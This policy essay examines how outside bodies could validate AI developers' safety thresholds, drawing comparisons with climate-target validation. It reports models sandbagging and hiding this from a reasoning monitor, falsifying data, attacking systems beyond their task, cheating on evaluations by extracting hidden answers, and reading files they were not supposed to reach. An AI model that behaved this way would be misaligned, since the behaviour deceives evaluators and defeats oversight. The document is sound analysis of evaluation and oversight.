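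Anthropic had already found the CB-2 threshold hard to apply. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its finding depends on distinguishing this kind of help from the particular help with new weapons that CB-2 describes, and only Anthropic has a formal role in drawing that distinction.

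The company places Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 between CB-1 and CB-2, but it gives Opus 5.5 an extra safeguard that restricts some biology research that could be used for harm. So a developer can add safeguards to a model that seems close to a threshold without declaring that the model has crossed it. This is prudent, but a validator that looked only at the threshold would miss some of the safeguards that protect the public.

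Anthropic uses words to rate another risk, that a model will cause catastrophic harm by acting in ways the company didn't intend. The system card for Mythos 5 first described this risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" elsewhere, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In August it raised its estimate to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity testing. An outsider can see that the estimate rose, but can't tell from the words how far it would have to rise before Anthropic delayed a release.

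### Anthropic changes its own policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that contains these thresholds. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of how Anthropic first applied the new version, the policy now gives less weight to deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold and more to assessing overall risk. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how the model affects the previous report.

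Anthropic had a practical reason for this change. The first model it assessed under the new policy, Claude Mythos Preview, scored near the maximum on many of the existing tests, so those tests could no longer measure how dangerous it was. A pass mark is of little use when every new model exceeds it. But an overall assessment depends more on judgment than a pass mark does, so an outside reviewer would find it harder to prove Anthropic wrong.

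The rewrite also loosened what Anthropic had promised to do. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this condition is that a pause by one company achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But the difficulty of measuring risk doesn't justify the condition, because a company can still promise to stop when it concludes that the risk is too high. The condition also adds to the judgments Anthropic makes about itself, since it must now decide how large its lead is.

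When a company drops a climate commitment, the SBTi labels the company on its public dashboard. When Anthropic removed a pledge from its policy, readers had to compare the two versions or rely on the press to find out. Anthropic didn't need outside approval for the removal because no outside body had approved the pledge.

### What outside testers saw

OpenAI gave several organizations access to Astra before its release. Apart from Irregular, they mostly examined its behavior and safeguards.

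| Tester | Main result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | In 60 of 499 simulated runs, Astra attacked systems outside its task when the instructions didn't mention internet access | Astra may behave differently outside a simulation |
| Apollo Research | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Three days of testing, and Astra often realized it was being tested |
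| SecureBio, a nonprofit | With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse | Answers that aren't refusals can differ in how dangerous they are |
| Four private testing organizations | They found no way around the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure | OpenAI's policies defined what counted |

AISI's result shows why a second set of tests is valuable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built its own test of whether a model stuck on a difficult task would break into a nearby system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI designed a different test, based on attacks on suppliers of open-source software, and Astra misbehaved in 12% of runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, the rate fell to 0.4%. A week after the launch-day card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed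 failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The testers said they could conclude little. Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehavior it found aren't substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. AISI found that Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning, which could help it evade monitoring. But AISI couldn't complete the tests that would show whether Astra does evade monitoring during long tasks.

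A model that knows it is being tested can deliberately underperform, a problem that climate validators don't have. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the threshold had been 75%, Astra would have appeared to be below it when it was actually above. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform by choice, but it does show that an outsider who only repeats the developer's tests might get the same wrong answer.

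### Access, money and the right to publish

An evaluator's access depends on the developer. SecureBio received versions of Astra that would answer harmful questions, which it needed to measure what the model knew. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

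The timing of a test can matter as much as the tester's access. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that AISI couldn't test the final version to confirm this, so the public had only OpenAI's word. The equivalent for a climate target would be a reviewer approving a draft without seeing the published version.

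Evaluators also differ in who pays them. The British government funds AISI, and donors fund METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Neither needs fees from the companies whose models it tests. A tester that needed those fees would have much the same problem as the auditors in Gujarat, who could be replaced by the factories they audited if they reported too much pollution.

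Even an evaluator that a company doesn't pay may not be free to publish. METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could pose catastrophic risks under a nondisclosure agreement. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report because METR had seen sensitive information. It said no other report on its website had required such approval. The disclosure helps, but readers still can't know whether the report would have been different without the approval requirement. An agreement could let the company remove trade secrets and dangerous details while leaving the conclusions to the evaluator.

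AISI publishes its own results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network in two of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that its simulations lacked some of the defenses of real networks. The published results show what the model can do under certain conditions, but they don't include a judgment on whether OpenAI's threshold is in the right place or whether GPT-5.5 has crossed it.

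By OpenAI's account, none of these evaluators had a vote in the decision to release Astra. They could influence OpenAI by finding something alarming, but OpenAI would judge how serious it was. Anthropic was in the same position when an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic reported the incident and rated it as low severity. The rating may well be right, but it was the company's own judgment of a problem the partner had found.

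In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding evaluators from outside organizations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and examine its final safeguards, which would address the main problems with the tests of GPT-5.5 and Astra. But better access doesn't give an evaluator the right to publish or to stop a release, and someone who works beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. The contracts will need to cover who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may disclose afterwards.

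### Laws and the White House accord

A law can require an auditor to judge a developer's safety threshold itself, or only to check whether the developer follows the framework it wrote. Under the second kind of law, a developer with a lax threshold could pass every audit.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more power than any of the evaluators have. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

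Developers may follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the law. A developer that signs the code first sets its own levels of risk, explains why they are appropriate and sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office. The code also calls for independent testing, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified tester and found none. The tester mainly examines the model rather than the threshold. But the Commission could find that a developer with a very lax threshold hasn't met its legal duty to reduce risk, so it can judge the threshold indirectly.

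In its 2025 form, California bill SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm. The organizations would need their own view of how much risk is acceptable, so they would come closer than today's evaluators to validating thresholds. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it wouldn't specify where a safety threshold should be.

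President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor of internal controls would normally check whether a company follows its own procedures. It could find that OpenAI had skipped its Safety Advisory Group, for example, but it would have no obvious reason to object if the group had followed every step and accepted a threshold that was too high. The accord has no legal force, so a company that disliked the auditor's findings could leave without breaking any law.

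## Designing an outside validator for AI safety thresholds

No outside body approves AI developers' safety thresholds the way the SBTi approves climate targets. One way to find out whether such a body could work is to take a real threshold through each of a validator's tasks. The design below is an illustration that nobody has adopted, and its numbers are examples that a real validator would have to justify.

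OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a capability as Critical if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". In cybersecurity, a model meets this definition if it can break into many well-protected systems without human help or devise new kinds of attack on them. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in this category, so Astra can serve as a test case.

| Task | The SBTi's choice | Does it transfer? | Replacement in the illustration |
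|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A minimum cut based on a global carbon budget | No | A test of what the model can attack, with a pass mark that a public body approves |
| Evidence and access | The company's documents | No | Reviewers run the model, including a version without safeguards |
| Reviewer | Three people at one organization | Partly | Two teams from different organizations |
| Payment | A published fee from each company | No | A compulsory levy on all developers |
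| Deadline | 40 to 60 business days for larger companies | Partly | Early approval of the test plan, then 20 business days for the final model |
| Refusal | Private, and the company can carry on as before | No | The developer must treat the model as Critical, and the validator publishes the result |
| Re-examination | Every five years | No | After six months or any major change |
| Revision | A council vote after at least 60 days of consultation | Partly | The same for looser rules, while stricter ones apply immediately |

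### A criterion without a carbon budget

The SBTi can calculate a minimum for each company because emissions have a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a cement works or an airline, so one company's cut can make up for another's increase. Dangerous AI capabilities can't be offset in this way. If four developers keep their models well below Critical and a fifth releases one above it without safeguards, people are still exposed to the danger from that fifth model.

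A validator could try to create a common unit by budgeting risk. Suppose a government accepted at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an AI model would cause a catastrophic cyberattack. Small probabilities roughly add up, so five developers could each have an allowance of 1 in 5,000. If a sixth entered the market, everyone's allowance would shrink to 1 in 6,000. But nobody can measure a model's risk well enough to tell 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 500. Anthropic, for example, gives one of its own risk estimates only as "low" or "very low".

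The validator would therefore have to base its minimum on what a model can do in a test. In the illustration, it chooses ten widely used systems with all current security updates. A model counts as Critical if it breaks into any two of them within 100 hours without human help. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, each in less than two days, so it would have crossed this threshold if the set had included both.

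If the rule required five successes, OpenAI could have reported two and kept Astra below Critical. The choice between two and five would matter as much as the SBTi's choice of a 4.2% yearly cut. Evidence on how many hospitals or banks use each system could inform that choice, but someone would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Experts would also have to judge whether an attack meets the other condition, being a new kind, because nobody can list attacks that no one has thought of yet.

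Numerical pass marks for AI already exist. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But developers compile the question banks themselves, with at least 500 questions of each type. A developer could leave out disguised requests and fill its bank with blunt ones that almost any model would refuse. The validator should therefore choose the test as well as the pass mark.

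This creates a secrecy problem that the SBTi doesn't have. The SBTi publishes its formulas, so outsiders can find errors in them. An AI validator could publish the rule of two in ten but not the names of the ten systems, because a developer that knew the names could train its model to fail on them. Published solutions could also end up in training data and make a model look more capable than it is. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without the auditor's consent. The validator could name the ten systems after replacing them, so others could judge whether they were a fair choice.

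### Evidence from a model that cheats

SBTi Services can judge a target from documents, but a reviewer of the Critical threshold has to run the model. The reviewer needs a version without safeguards, because the threshold concerns what the model could do if its safeguards failed or someone stole it.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks and take most of the company's statements at face value. They might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, auditors work for months, rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and check that the model they tested is the one in use.

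The illustration requires the second level, because a short test can easily miss a dangerous ability. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw two. Even at this level, auditors assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Only the two highest levels would detect most deliberate concealment, such as a secret training run, and Brundage and colleagues consider one very difficult today and the other infeasible. For now, the validator would have to accept some risk that a developer was hiding a more dangerous model.

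If a developer withheld access without a good reason, the validator would treat the model as Critical. Auditors in other fields draw similar conclusions when a client withholds evidence.

Unlike reviewing a climate target, reviewing an AI safety threshold could also cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The validator would need isolated computers at least as secure as the developer's, and might need to run the most dangerous tests on the developer's premises.

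Good access doesn't guarantee a clear result, as METR (2026) found in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model can complete half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

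The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. The last column of the table adds an imaginary threshold of 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result with a 50-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unclear |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Above |

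METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model didn't reach another of OpenAI's thresholds, Critical for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but a validator that did the same would be using the developer's evidence to settle a question that its own test had left open. METR also warns readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. It adds that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

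A validator could avoid part of the problem by deciding before the test how to score cheating. The right rule depends on the threshold. A model that steals the answer in a programming test hasn't shown that it can write the program, but in a hacking test, stealing a hidden answer may be exactly the ability the validator is looking for. In the illustration, a break-in would therefore count as a success even if the model used a route the testers hadn't intended.

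The validator also needs a rule for results that remain unclear. The SBTi can reject a submission if the company doesn't resolve a reviewer's questions, and the AI validator could likewise treat a model as Critical until the evidence showed otherwise. OpenAI did something similar when it paused some work on Astra before classifying the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

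Models soon outgrow the tests, as Claude Mythos Preview did at Anthropic, and under this rule the validator could then never rule out that a new model was Critical. The developer should be able to ask for a harder test, which the validator would have to prepare in advance.

### Two teams and the cost of one error

If the SBTi's reviewers wrongly approve five targets in every hundred, total emissions may still fall because of the other 95, but a correct decision about one AI model does not offset a wrong decision about another. OpenAI's framework also focuses on harms that are severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", so there may be no chance to correct the error later.

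Suppose a validator reviews 20 Critical models a year and has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing each one. The chance of at least one such error in a year is 18%. Over five years and 100 models, it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A wrongly cleared model wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster, but few people would accept those odds. If a second team also reviewed every model with a 1% error rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, both teams would miss the same model only once in 10,000 reviews. The five-year risk of wrongly clearing a model would then fall to about 1%.

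In practice, some of the two teams' mistakes would be related. Both teams might use the same weak test, or the model might recognize both tests and deliberately do badly. The second team should therefore design its own tests instead of repeating the first team's. This approach is closer to the SBTi's 2020 rule, which required reviewers from different organizations, than to its current procedure.

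There might be enough people to staff an outside validator. If five developers each released four models a year, and each model needed six reviewers for two months, the validator would need 20 full-time reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations specializing in safety evaluation employ a few hundred people in total, though not all of them have the right cybersecurity skills.

Many of the experts own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. This is a sensible compromise while experts are scarce. The validator should publish its team's shareholdings and past employment, since a reader might view a finding differently if half the team used to work for the developer.

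### Five clients instead of 11,000

The SBTi says over 11,000 companies and financial institutions rely on it. If they all paid equal fees, each would supply about 0.01% of the SBTi's income, and none could threaten it by leaving. A validator with only five clients paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a full second-level audit might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million for each of 20 reviews, the validator would need $20 million a year, or $4 million from each of the five developers. If one left, the validator would have to replace that money or dismiss four of its 20 reviewers. Even without an explicit threat, the validator would know that an unwelcome finding might lead a developer to leave.

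Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. If every client paid the same, a validator would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven developers with models this advanced. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or using auditors who also serve other AI companies. Raising the limit would do little to reduce the validator's dependence on each client. Serving other companies would help more, as long as the validator didn't sell them advice.

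A levy would separate payment from individual reviews, so a developer would owe the money whatever the validator found. If the five developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.02% would raise the $20 million. But a levy requires a law, and a legislature that disliked the validator could lower the rate.

Developers could set up a pooled fund sooner because it needs no law. A plan published by Tech Policy Press proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with clear rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods assessors may use. Independent management would also reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Anthropic has endorsed paying evaluators from a pool. However, if the same five developers contributed equally,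 each could still remove 20% of the money by leaving. The pool would protect individual reviewers from a particular developer, but not the whole arrangement. Contributors could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance.

Assigning auditors stops a developer from choosing the most lenient one. It could be combined with either a levy or a pool, much as the researchers in Gujarat combined random assignment with central payment. But with only three or four qualified organizations, each would review the same developer repeatedly and might come to depend on its goodwill.

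Reviewers would still need access, however they were paid or assigned. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". If the developer controlled access, even a reviewer with secure funding could soften a report to avoid losing it. The law or contract that created the levy would therefore also need to guarantee access.

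Brundage and colleagues mention insurers as another possible source of payment, since they have a financial reason to estimate risks accurately. But an insurer pays only up to its policy limit, so with a $1 billion limit, it would have little financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one. Because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model and call for urgent research. The illustration uses a levy with assigned auditors, mainly because a developer couldn't avoid the levy after a bad result.

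### Reviewing models that change within months

OpenAI began to release Astra about four weeks after it first announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. If a 60-business-day review had started with that announcement, it would have ended around the end of October, eight weeks after the release began. A delay that long might be reasonable if it avoided a disaster. But if every review caused one, developers would press hard for exemptions, especially if a competitor outside the system could release its model sooner.

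The validator could do the slow work before a model is ready. It would approve the wording of the threshold, the pass mark and the test plan months in advance, then test early versions during training. Only the final check would need to fit into 20 business days. Developers have already moved partly in this direction. OpenAI plans to let outside evaluators work from the training stage onward, according to *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型「降價」搶客*, a Chinese-language World Journal article that relays a Bloomberg report.

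If the validator missed its deadline, that shouldn't count as approval. The developer could instead ask a regulator to decide within ten more days, so that a slow validator couldn't delay a release indefinitely.

A refusal would also need stronger consequences than it has at the SBTi. In the illustration, if the validator found the threshold too lax, the developer would have to use the validator's minimum. If the validator found that a model had crossed the threshold, the developer would have to apply the safeguards it had promised for a Critical model, even if it disagreed with the finding. It could still release the model once those safeguards were sufficient, as OpenAI did with Astra.

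The validator would publish both kinds of decision, perhaps after a few weeks' delay. If it immediately announced that a model could break into well-protected systems, thieves would learn that the model was worth stealing, so the developer should have time to secure it first. The validator would share its full reasons, including any details of unpatched flaws, only with the developer and the regulator.

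An approval would also have to expire much sooner than under the SBTi's five-year cycle. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol about ten weeks before OpenAI began releasing Astra. At that pace, a five-year cycle would cover about 26 models. Brundage and colleagues propose that an approval lapse when the conditions behind it change. In the illustration, an approval would cover one version of a model with one set of safeguards. It would end after six months, or earlier if the developer retrained the model, gave it important new tools, weakened a safeguard or had a serious incident.

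Even an unchanged model might need a new review, because someone could find a better way to use it, such as having hundreds of copies divide up an attack. The model could then cross a threshold it had been below a month earlier. A company's 2025 emissions, by contrast, don't rise because someone thinks of a new way to run its factories.

The last task is handling revisions to the thresholds. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company about to cross a threshold is poorly placed to decide alone where that threshold should be, though it may have good reasons to change it. Much of OpenAI's framework, for example, dated from 2023.

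In the illustration, OpenAI could tighten its threshold at any time but would need approval to loosen it. The validator could also tighten its own minimum immediately if it learned of a new danger, then hold a consultation within 90 days on whether to keep the change. The test would partly update itself, because it uses systems with current security updates. A model that broke into three systems in 2026 might break into only one in 2027 because defenses had improved, which would put it below the threshold. The validator would then have to check how many hospitals and banks had installed those updates.

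### Who should run the validator

Hadfield and Clark would have governments license private regulators and require developers to hire one. The government would set the required result, and the private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve it. Their example about biological weapons applies this to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A group of experts would license a testing company only if its methods gave high confidence that even the strongest known attacks couldn't get a model to help non-state groups make certain toxins.

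Government licensing of private regulators would correct an important weakness of the SBTi, which writes its own criteria without any public authority over them. It would also give skilled engineers a reason to build better tests. Hadfield and Clark argue that government employees lack the incentives to do this work and that governments struggle to hire such engineers. A developer could choose a cheaper regulator but not a laxer one, because every regulator would have to meet the same standard to keep its license.

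That depends on whether the government can measure the result. It can count car accidents and withdraw the license of a regulator whose clients have too many, but it can't wait to count AI-assisted biological attacks. A lax regulator and a strict one might both have a perfect record for years, and developers would have a strong incentive to choose the lax one. Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping predicts something similar when users can't tell which certifiers are strict.

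Hadfield and Clark recognize some of these dangers. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak American oversight of Boeing before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. They also concede that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study that models such markets, raises doubts about whether start-ups in this field could avoid being bought by AI companies. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would hire a regulator, although the proposal would also restrict the company.

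Independent auditors could start sooner because they don't need a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that the institute mainly aims to make auditing possible, not to become the auditor. He and his coauthors argue that outsiders can't judge safety from public documents alone, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret. An auditor could examine those details and publish a conclusion that others could rely on. Brundage and his coauthors also want a public body to inspect the auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones.

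This handles verification well, but it mostly leaves open who decides whether a threshold is strict enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed criteria that are detailed enough yet, so an auditor would have little basis for calling OpenAI's Critical threshold too high. Several coauthors also work for organizations that test AI models and could gain from more demand for audits.

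Compulsory audits could also encourage developers to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do this when an assessment only serves to meet a legal requirement. The SBTi's public checklist carries a similar risk. Surprise tests and changing targets would make minimal compliance harder, since a developer couldn't prepare for exactly what the auditor would check.

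A public regulator could decide what level of danger is acceptable, demand access, collect the levy and stop a release, all with more democratic authority than a charity or a company. The claim that governments can't hire the necessary experts also looks too strong. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, whereas METR has at most about 50 employees.

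A regulator depends on politicians, who can cut its budget or tell it to favor the country's leading developer. A government might also want a model with Critical hacking abilities for its own intelligence agencies. The regulator's power would end at the border, so a developer could move its riskiest work abroad. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, but the statement doesn't give a regulator in one country the right to inspect a laboratory in another.

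The remaining option is to leave the judgment to developers and require them to disclose more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a strong version of the case for trusting a developer. The company reviews a model before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and again before public release. It also uses its strongest models to attack its own containment, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. No outside team could follow a model as closely or react as quickly as OpenAI's staff, who can pause a training run the same day they notice something wrong.

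The main reply is that some developers keep their promises much less well than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on how far their public conduct showed that they had kept their commitments to the American government. The best scored 83% and the worst 13%. Some of the low scores may reflect poor disclosure, but under this option the public would rely on disclosure. No researcher appears to have compared AI commitments with corporate climate targets in detail. There is a similarity, however, with the companies that quietly dropped their 2020 climate targets, since in both cases the public couldn't rely on a promise alone.

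OpenAI says only that its safety group and a committee of its parent foundation's board "may" review and oversee its decisions. Even if both did so carefully, the public wouldn't know whether a competitor had set its threshold at the same level.

A mixed arrangement could give each task to whoever is best placed to do it. The developer would test its model first, because it knows the model best and can act fastest. Two assigned teams from independent organizations, funded by the levy, would then check the result. A public regulator would approve the minimum threshold, hear appeals and enforce refusals. It would need enough experts to notice when the independent teams had become too lenient, but it wouldn't need to build every test itself.

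A government would be most tempted to leave out the regulator's approval of the minimum, since that is the hardest part politically. California has enacted its two bills on AI auditors, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though neither requires developers to be audited. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the governor then asked experts to consider compulsory outside verification of developers' safety frameworks. The proposal refers to standards that an independent verification organization deems adequate. Under that wording, a private organization would decide what was strict enough, as the SBTi does for climate targets, but developers would no longer be free to ignore its decision.
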